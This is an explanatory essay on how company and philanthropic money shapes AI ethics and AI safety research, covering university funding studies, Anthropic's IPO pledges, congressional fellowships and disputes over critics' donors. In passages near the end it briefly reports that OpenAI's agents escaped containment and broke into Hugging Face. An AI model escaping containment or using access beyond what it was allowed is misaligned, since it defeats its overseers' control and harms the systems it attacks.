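*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) is the best-known attempt to measure company money in AI ethics. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco company Philip Morris secretly looked for European scientists who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. Mohamed Abdalla studied computer science at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla was at Harvard Medical School.

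They chose four leading universities, Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and listed the 267 tenure-track research professors in their computer science departments. They then searched each professor's website for any grant or award the professor had ever received from 14 companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. If a website gave too little information, they marked the funding as unknown. They counted someone as an ethics researcher if that person had published at least one paper on AI's ethics or social effects between January 2015 and April 2020.

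The ranges in the table run from the funded share if none of the professors with unknown funding had taken company money to the share if all of them had.

| Professors | Number | Funding known | Funded by the companies | Range | Any tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 (52%) | 29–73% | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 83 | 48 (58%) | 36–74% | 75 of 85 (88%) |
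| With an ethics paper | 49 | 33 | 19 (58%) | 39–71% | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 58% for ethics researchers is 19 people out of 33. At the rate for all computer scientists it would have been 17, two fewer, and AI researchers in general also had a rate of 58%. These figures don't suggest that companies singled out ethics researchers, but they do suggest that ethics researchers in these departments were no more independent of the industry than the colleagues whose products they might criticise.

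The 97% figure is less reliable than it looks. A single internship was enough to count a professor as a "yes", but a "no" required a record complete enough to rule out every job, grant and fellowship. Most professors without ties to the companies were therefore probably among the 16 unknowns.

Abdalla and Abdalla also looked beyond computer science departments. They found that ten of 17 commentaries on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to the companies. At NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser affiliated with one of the companies, and the heads of AI at large banks ran the other. FAccT, the ethics camp's own conference, took money from Google in each of its first three years.

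None of this shows that the money changed anyone's conclusions. The Abdallas counted a small award from 2005 the same as a large current grant, and they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Researchers studying the tobacco industry could make that comparison, and lawsuits gave them the companies' internal documents. The industry's research council had paid for nearly 2,600 papers by 1986, while its lawyers turned down proposals that described nicotine as addictive. The lawyers preferred to fund work on other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

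The Abdallas accept that the analogy is imperfect. They say they can't prove that technology companies mean to influence academics, and concede that most people think the companies have done more good than harm. Deaths from smoking are also easier to identify than damage from a recommendation algorithm. They kept the comparison partly for its shock value, because colleagues who read early drafts couldn't see how funding might sway research and trusted peer review to catch any bias, although medicine had peer review too.

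Their disclosures show how hard it is to avoid ties to the industry. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, and some of his funding came from Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry.

### The charge against "ethical AI"

In *The Intercept* in December 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame accused the technology industry of promoting "ethical AI" to avoid regulation. Ochigame had belonged to an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, one of the two hosts of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative.

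In Ochigame's account, governments can leave a technology such as face recognition to voluntary principles, pass mild laws that require technical adjustments but don't much affect profits, or restrict or ban it. Ochigame argued that companies favoured the first two options to prevent the third, and that academics helped them by treating injustice as something that better principles or fairer software could fix.

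The main example was the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 with nonprofits and universities as members. According to *Big Tech Companies' Impact on Research* (Hassanpour, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), a student report that summarises the article, the Partnership's staff asked academics in 2018 to contribute to a joint statement to California officials about a bill that would end cash bail and extend the use of risk scores. Ochigame and several Media Lab colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use such scores to jail people before trial, and the Partnership's recommendations contradicted that conclusion. Abdalla and Abdalla quote a complaint from inside the membership that neither the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) nor MIT "nor any other nonprofit has any power in this partnership".

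The Partnership described itself as a resource for policymakers, not a campaigning body. That description is a poor defense in the California episode, because its staff wrote that they saw room to affect the legislation.

The better replies concern the wider field. Computer scientists were publishing on algorithmic discrimination, and had started the FAT ML workshop in 2014, before the companies founded the Partnership, so the industry joined a discussion others had begun. Company-linked money also helped win the kind of restriction that Ochigame said companies feared. The Initiative supported the ACLU campaign in Massachusetts that helped win local bans on government use of face recognition. Reid Hoffman, one of the Initiative's two largest donors, was at the time on the board of Microsoft, which sold face recognition software.

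The legal scholar Elettra Bietti objected to such criticism for a different reason in a paper she presented at the FAccT conference in January 2020. She agreed that companies used the language of ethics as cover, but warned that some critics had come to dismiss moral reasoning itself, which people need to explain why a technology is wrong.

Ochigame's evidence supports a claim about what the companies wanted from "ethical AI", but much of the scholarship doesn't fit that claim. The charge holds up best for the Partnership on AI (PAI). Access Now, a human rights organisation, resigned from it in October 2020, saying it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or led them to consult civil society regularly. Not every funder shares that verdict, since Humanity AI gave the Partnership $500,000 in 2026.

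### Refusing the money

AI Now has not always refused company money. When Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it in 2017, Crawford worked at Microsoft and Whittaker at Google. Other groups and researchers began refusing company money after Google forced Gebru out. In 2021 FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship. Three groups that support under-represented researchers, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, also stopped taking Google's money, and Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 Google award.

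Abdalla and Abdalla would go further and require financial independence of anyone who claims to study technology's effects on society. They cite a public health argument that disclosure only tells readers that a conflict exists, and that the remedy is to end or severely limit the relationship that creates it. As first steps, they propose that all researchers post their complete funding online and that universities publish their position on company grants. They also suggest housing AI ethics outside computer science departments, so that engineers could keep their industry partners.

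Refusing industry money is hardest for computer scientists who want to test commercial models, because they need the companies' cooperation. The Abdallas acknowledge that critical work is nearly impossible when companies protect their systems as trade secrets. They want laws that require companies to give unaffiliated researchers access.

A refusal to take industry money also rarely covers the sources of a donor's own income. Mozilla gets most of its income from search engine fees, chiefly from Google, and is a member of Humanity AI, which funds AI Now and DAIR. Google has no say in those grants, and the amount that reaches either institute is small, so this is a much weaker tie than an award from Google.

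### Safety donors as backers and shareholders

In the safety camp, donors first gave money to the companies. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit and had much richer backers. Open Philanthropy expected to benefit mainly from a close relationship with the laboratory, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

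Neither Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, according to Forbes India, so the grant gave them no shares to sell. The conflict was that the same organisation helped to govern a leading AI company and paid for much of the outside research on whether such companies were safe. If OpenAI turned out to be reckless, its largest safety funder would have to admit that its own grant had helped the company.

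Open Philanthropy's influence on OpenAI was real but didn't last. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year, and in November 2023 she was one of four directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

The Amodeis and five colleagues had by then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, and the safety donors bought shares in it. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. FTX invested about $500 million the next year. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold that stake in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying customers and other creditors.

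Forbes India estimated Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic at $500 million in mid-November 2025. Earlier that year, the couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They can no longer get richer from Anthropic's success, but the causes they support, including AI safety, can still benefit. If the vehicle has kept the shares, they could now be worth $2 billion or more, and any rise in their price leaves more money to give. Moskovitz's main fortune began with shares in Facebook, now Meta, which also builds advanced AI models.

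Tallinn, an Anthropic shareholder, is a director of the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 call for a pause applied to Anthropic too. This is reasonable evidence that his stake did not decide his views, though it is weaker evidence of how his grantees feel when they criticise Anthropic.

Companies have also paid safety researchers directly, for example through the industry's AI Safety Fund. In December 2023 OpenAI, with support from Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling systems smarter than people. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. The grants came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company dissolved five months later. Under the Abdallas' definition, any professor who received one of these grants counts as having taken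 Big Tech money.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It priced them at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The founders, the staff and the company have promised to give shares away.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Employees have pledged shares to charities of their choice, and Anthropic matches their gifts, three shares for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. About half of the workforce takes part, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company has also put 5% of its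 shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

The table values all four at $83 a share. For the employees' gifts and the company's match, it converts a TechCrunch estimate based on a price of about $95, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

| Source | Approximate value | When the shares can move | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
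| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Up to 29% of their holdings by mid-May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Each co-founder |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | A small part at once, most from spring 2027 | Each employee |
| Company's match | $46 billion | As employees give | Employees, in effect |
| Public Benefit Fund | $71 billion | Schedule not announced | Anthropic |

The total is about $250 billion, a sixth of the company. Anthropic's own figure is roughly a fifth.

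#### What can yet be sold

Almost all of this money has been promised but not yet given. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first set of results, according to Mint. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, price and date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. The restrictions also cover gifts, and Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

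The founders' shares stay locked longer, until Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027 or a year after the prospectus, whichever comes first, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. They may transfer up to 29% of their holdings about six months earlier, in the spring. That portion is worth about $41 billion at the offering price, and giving all of it away would fulfill little more than a third of their pledge. Reports of the pledge mention no deadline.

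The value of these pledges also changes with the share price. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the founders' pledge was worth about $38 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Its value has since tripled, though no founder has pledged more shares. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $88.30 on its second, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That cut the pledge from about $150 billion to $119 billion, a drop of about 30 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

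The sums already committed or given are much smaller. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers and has given $50 million to the city of San Francisco. Together, these equal 0.1% of the total in the table.

#### Who decides

The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the payout and disclosure rules for foundations don't apply to it. In The New Indian Express, Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University points out that this lets Anthropic keep control of the decisions and choose what to disclose. The fund could give nothing, whereas under the 5% payout rule for foundations it would have to give away about $3.5 billion a year.

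Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's work and has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving. In October it said it would announce the fund's governance in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Until then, the best guide to who controls the fund is who controls the company. A majority of the seven co-founders directs 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, including the election of some directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The co-founders therefore have the largest say over the company that owns the $71 billion fund, and they also choose what happens to their own $112 billion.

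Putting shares into the fund is only a pledge, not a commitment or a payment, because the shares have moved from Anthropic to a company it owns and no charity has received them.

Each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a set level, its board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund. The next threshold is $124.50 a share, according to UA.News. At that price the fund's present holding would be worth about $106 billion and the extra shares about $42 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price would roughly double the fund. An organisation hoping for grants from the fund would have an unusually strong reason to want Anthropic's shares to do well.

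Safety nonprofits may get less from the fund than from Anthropic's employees. Anthropic says it will keep most of its safety research in-house and use the fund for other kinds of giving (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Its example is addressing AI's effect on jobs, possibly by paying affected people directly. That is closer to the ethics camp's subject, and an institute that studies automation at work may have to decide whether to apply. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that the employees' money will go largely to AI safety and to organisations linked to effective altruism.

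### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds 26% of the company's shares. The stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment, according to The New Indian Express. At the same time, the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for work on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. In October 2026 it awarded $50 million, equal to 0.2% of that amount, to community nonprofits.

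The foundation formally governs OpenAI through its power to appoint the company's board. In 2025, however, most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on that board. A grant officer at the foundation would know that an award to one of OpenAI's critics would be reviewed by people responsible for OpenAI's business. The foundation's wealth also depends almost entirely on one company's shares, a problem Ford avoids by diversifying its endowment.

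### Whether to accept

Donations from AI company employees could make the safety camp much less dependent on Coefficient Giving. If a tenth of the $66 billion in employees' gifts and company matches went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $660 million a year. If Coefficient Giving kept committing $1 billion a year and the smaller funders gave about $260 million, its share of the funding would fall from four-fifths to about half. Thousands of employees would also be deciding separately where to give.

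Anthropic money is safer than FTX's was because Anthropic earns revenue from a real product. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that no bankruptcy court would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares the way one did with FTX's gifts. Supporters can also argue that the companies create the risks and should pay for studying them. A donor's conflict of interest also shrinks once the shares are sold, and an evaluator that has already received cash has no further stake in Anthropic's share price unless it hopes for another gift.

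The strongest objection is that most organisations hope for another gift. In the illustration above, about a third of the field's money would depend on one company's shares, and the donors would work there. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, quotes a forum user who expects such donors to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Donors could favour groups whose proposals would burden Anthropic little. MIRI, which wants development stopped, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, would probably get less. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, already accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. She has offered no public proof, and Coefficient Giving turns down many applicants, but such accusations would be much more common if Anthropic's staff funded the field.

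Stan warns that a crash in AI shares could eliminate funding for outside scrutiny of AI companies. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Redwood depends on money from Coefficient Giving, which expects the next wave of donations to come from AI fortunes. For now, the warning is mostly about the future, because Redwood's grant does not depend on an AI company going public.

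The conflict of interest is greatest for groups that might check Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the policy's development, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. He has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations to the nonprofits best placed to do such reviews.

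An evaluator that bans direct company funding can still receive company money through matched employee gifts. If a longer-serving Anthropic employee gives it shares worth $100,000, Anthropic's match could add $300,000, so three-quarters of the gift would be company money. If the employee gives through a donor-advised fund, the public won't know that Anthropic's staff paid for the review. An evaluator that wants to keep its independence would have to refuse matched gifts, ask donors whether they hold shares in the companies it tests, and publish the answers. It could also limit how much of its budget comes from any one company's staff. With a 10% limit, an evaluator that spends $10 million a year could take at most $1 million from each company's staff.

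## What a funder's identity says about a claim

Readers of an evaluator's published donor list have to decide what to make of it. Some will give the evaluator's word less weight because a donor may have picked people who already agreed with him, and this can be sound. Others will conclude that a claim is false because of who paid for it, a mistake that logicians call the genetic fallacy. The payment may explain why the public heard the claim, but it is not evidence about whether the claim is true.

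### How much a paid warning should count

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. Each expert has an 80% chance of warning about a dangerous system and a 20% chance of warning about a safe one. Out of 100 such systems, an expert would warn about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 18 of the 90 safe ones. A warning from a randomly chosen expert is therefore right 8 times out of 26, and should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 31%.

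A funder who wants the public to hear a warning won't choose an expert at random. If the funder can look through 20 experts who form their opinions independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be worried even about a safe system. The listener would almost certainly have heard a warning whether or not the system was safe, so the warning should barely change their estimate of the risk.

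The expert in this example is sincere and would have given the same opinion without the grant, so selection alone removes most of the testimony's value. But this only returns the listener's estimate to 10%, and learning about the funder doesn't justify concluding that the system must be safe.

The table adds three other cases, with invented probabilities.

| What the listener learns | Chance of learning it if the system is dangerous | Chance if it is safe | New estimate of danger |
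|---|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen expert warns | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| A funder presents one worried expert out of 20 | Almost 100% | 99% | 10% |
| An expert warns although their employer discourages it | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| A repeatable safety test, the only one run, fails | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| A funder runs 20 tests and publishes one failure | Almost 100% | 64% | 15% |

A warning is more credible when the speaker had a reason to keep quiet. The funder's identity matters least when anyone can repeat the test behind a claim. But a funder can choose which results to report as well as which people to fund, so readers also need to know how many tests were run.

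### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy, and another senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. Lazzaro described the influence as covert.

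The grant records support the claim about money better than the claim about secrecy. Open Philanthropy lists $2,869,940 awarded in January 2022 for that year's 15 technology policy fellows, or about $191,000 each including training and other costs. The entry names every fellow and host. Two fellows worked for the Senate, three in federal departments and ten at think tanks and nonprofits. Some worked on biosecurity instead of AI. One host was the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group that Humanity AI has since funded.

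The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also helped start, runs a similar programme. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, and Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to put its staff into Congress. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and leaves the host office in charge of the work. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

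Stretton's description fits Open Philanthropy imperfectly, because it was a grant-maker, though its main donors held shares in Anthropic. Horizon's reply is incomplete too. A senator can discount a witness whose funder is known, but can't easily see which experts an aide left off the invitation list. Senator Jim Banks, for example, hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill giving American customers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. If so, Banks's colleagues would have reason to ask what alternatives he had considered, but they would still have to judge the bill on its merits.

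In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were similarly supporting fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, as The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* recounts. These companies stood to gain or lose money from the laws under discussion, so their conflict of interest was more direct than Open Philanthropy's. They also had other ways to reach Congress. Five of the largest technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of that year's Open Philanthropy fellowship. Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) reports that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Texas that year to meet companies that wanted Congress to block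 state AI laws.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means frightening the government into rules that Anthropic can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

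Sacks's other accusation, in November 2025, was that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion on turning Americans against AI. In the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups and their donors. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor in her account, replied that it valued AI's benefits and supported nonpartisan work on its risks.

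The $1 billion is plausible, since Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute could account for two-thirds of it at its paper value. But Sacks needed to show that the money had changed public opinion, and his evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The same Ipsos survey found 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, and a campaign aimed at Americans would hardly have made Canadians and the Dutch just as wary. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the public worries mostly about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the risks these billionaires stress. This agrees with the message-testing study by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which extinction came last. Adelstein also pointed out that when rich people agree that a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument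 against it".

The charge against Anthropic is harder to assess because a company that sells AI has commercial reasons for what it says about regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz replies on his blog, thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction, and that some worried employees resign in order to speak. He argues that companies using fear as marketing would do the opposite. Mowshowitz has helped to allocate Jaan Tallinn's grants, so a sceptic may discount his reading, but resignations are public and anyone can check them. The resignations are good evidence that those employees are sincere, but not that they are right, and are weak evidence about the motives of the chief executives who stay.

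Sacks's opponents have made the same kind of argument against him. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported criticism of his holdings. In March 2026 he was chosen to co-chair the presidential science council, and the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, objects that 12 of the council's 13 members are industry executives or investors with large stakes in AI. These interests are a good reason to check his figures, but they don't show that he is wrong.

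Some later attacks don't concern AI. In 2026 a White House memo accused effective altruism of preferring to save "shrimp over families", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Some effective altruists fund work on the welfare of farmed shrimp, but that has no bearing on whether people could lose control of an AI system.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

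OpenAI used its litigation with Elon Musk to find out who was paying its critics. By October 2025 it had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits for documents, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon said that Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, had sided with Musk early in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know about any ties to competitors.

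Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that Musk "doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him" (quoted in *OpenAI #15* on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi). Calvin allowed that asking only about funders might have been fair, but he objected that OpenAI also demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the Midas Project, another critic, received a nearly identical subpoena demanding all its communications with journalists. Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how it fitted with other standards.

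The only link between Musk and Encode in the public record is indirect. The Future of Life Institute, an early recipient of Musk's money, has funded Encode. But the institute has relied mostly on Buterin's gift since 2021, so hardly any of Encode's money could have been Musk's.

A payment from Musk would have been relevant to whether Encode objected to OpenAI's restructuring for its own reasons or on behalf of a rival. It would not have helped legislators decide whether whistleblowers needed protection. Demanding messages about a bill does not help identify a donor, and it makes criticism more expensive for groups that can't easily afford lawyers.

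### The investigators of the Hugging Face attack

In 2026 the Stanford Review used the same tactic against groups that test AI systems. Its article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* accuses a network of donors and nonprofits of exploiting the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and presents METR and Redwood Research's investigation as part of the campaign. Some of the connections it draws are weak. For example, it ties one advocate to FTX because he worked for Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025, although FTX's fund had collapsed in 2022.

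Redwood depends on Coefficient Giving for funding, but OpenAI itself has said that its agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face. Even a reader who distrusts Redwood's donors can rely on that admission, because OpenAI had strong reason not to make it.

The writer Kevin Bass has accused METR of a conflict of interest over its reviews of Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes his argument that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help pay for METR's work, but does not verify it. METR refuses money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing. Moskovitz says the shares are all in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Neither reply rules out that METR's staff go easier on Anthropic. A fair test would compare METR's and the British government institute's findings on the same Anthropic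 models, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Attacks on the ethics camp

No one appears to have run a similar campaign against an AI ethics group over its foundation backers. Vice-President JD Vance attacked Ford and Open Society for their politics in general. The closest case may be OpenAI's subpoena to the San Francisco Foundation, which had criticised the company's restructuring, but the foundation is a funder, not a research group.

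Critics of academics who work on AI's social effects have mostly objected to company money. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* examined a private meeting that Congressman Ro Khanna held in February 2024 on AI's effects on workers, education and elections. It found that the meeting was dominated by people with ties to the technology industry, including Fei-Fei Li, whose Stanford institute has support from Google and Microsoft. Those ties gave Khanna reason to seek out other advisers too, but they alone don't show that anyone gave him bad advice.

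### Two disgraced donors

Critics have used Jeffrey Epstein's gifts against the ethics camp and Sam Bankman-Fried's against the safety camp. Rodrigo Ochigame began his 2019 attack on "ethical AI" by noting the irony that Joi Ito, who had just resigned over his ties to Epstein, had led academic work on ethics.

A law firm that MIT hired to investigate reported in January 2020 that Epstein had given the university $850,000 between 2002 and 2017, including $525,000 to the Media Lab. All but $100,000 arrived after his 2008 conviction for a sex offence involving a minor. Three of MIT's vice-presidents learned of the gifts and the conviction in 2013 and allowed further donations, provided they were small and MIT didn't publicise them. They had the information that vetting is supposed to supply, but they accepted the money and withheld the donor's name from the people who might have objected.

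Bankman-Fried's grantees had much less information about their donor. He is serving a 25-year sentence, imposed in 2024 according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. His company, FTX, had professional investors and auditors, and even its customers didn't know their money was missing. But *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned leaders of effective altruism about his conduct years earlier. A small laboratory couldn't have audited FTX, but it could have asked the movement's leaders what they knew. It could also have kept a reserve in case one new donor failed.

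Epstein's money had no documented connection with the findings of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which MIT co-hosted. He is not among the donors listed in the Initiative's closing review. Fraud at FTX also does not invalidate the research that FTX paid for. If a mathematician had used an FTX grant to prove a theorem about AI systems, other mathematicians could still have checked the proof line by line.

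The Media Lab offered guidance on ethics while its leaders concealed a donor, and effective altruists claimed to be unusually good at weighing risks but missed a large one among their own funders. People may reasonably consider these scandals when deciding whether to trust either group's judgement without supporting evidence.

### Disclosure, firewalls and mixed funding

The most common remedy is to tell readers who paid. In its article about Anthropic's employees, Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving was its main funder and that its publisher had received money from Longview Philanthropy and one of the people interviewed. Disclosure helps honest speakers most. In the earlier example, a listener who thinks a warning is equally likely to come from a random expert or a hand-picked one should reach an estimate of 14%. Learning that nobody hand-picked the expert raises the estimate to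 31%.

Donors can easily avoid disclosure under American election law. Political committees called super PACs must name their donors, but some nonprofits that fund them need not. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that one such nonprofit, Public First Action, had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs that support AI safeguards. Public First Action itself campaigns for transparency at AI companies. Transformer's funding comes largely from the safety camp, so its criticism deserves more weight than an opponent's would.

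The disclosure rules worked better for Leading the Future, a group that opposes tight restrictions on AI. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million while he and other executives publicly supported safety commitments. OpenAI said the gift was personal, and Brockman had earlier written that being "pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". A gift of this size is good evidence of what Brockman wants from Congress, but it doesn't show whether the restrictions are a good idea.

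Medicine has better evidence on disclosure. In a 2012 experiment in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of the trial and the stated funder. The doctors trusted trials less when the stated funder was a drug company, and they marked down rigorous trials about as much as poor ones. Readers could similarly discount an AI evaluator's careful work because of an unpopular donor.

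Firewalls, such as Horizon's rule that host offices direct its fellows and Anthropic's rule on outside reviewers, keep the donor away from decisions about the work. The sceptical essays by Horizon's fellows are some evidence that Horizon follows its rule. But a firewall that applies only after hiring can't undo selection in hiring, and nobody seems to have measured whether fellows' views differ from those of equally qualified applicants whom Horizon rejected.

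Mixed funding makes it less risky to offend any one donor, but this helps only if the donors want different things. If ten donors all favour the same kind of expert, a listener should discount that expert's warning almost as heavily as if there were only one donor. Horizon says its many donors span the ideological spectrum, but the $11.8 million it received in 2023 came from one couple's foundation.

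Congress could also hire its own experts. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* argues that this would make Congress less reliant on industry briefings and outside fellows. Paying them with public money would remove private donors from the arrangement, but not political pressure. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when a new majority defunded it.
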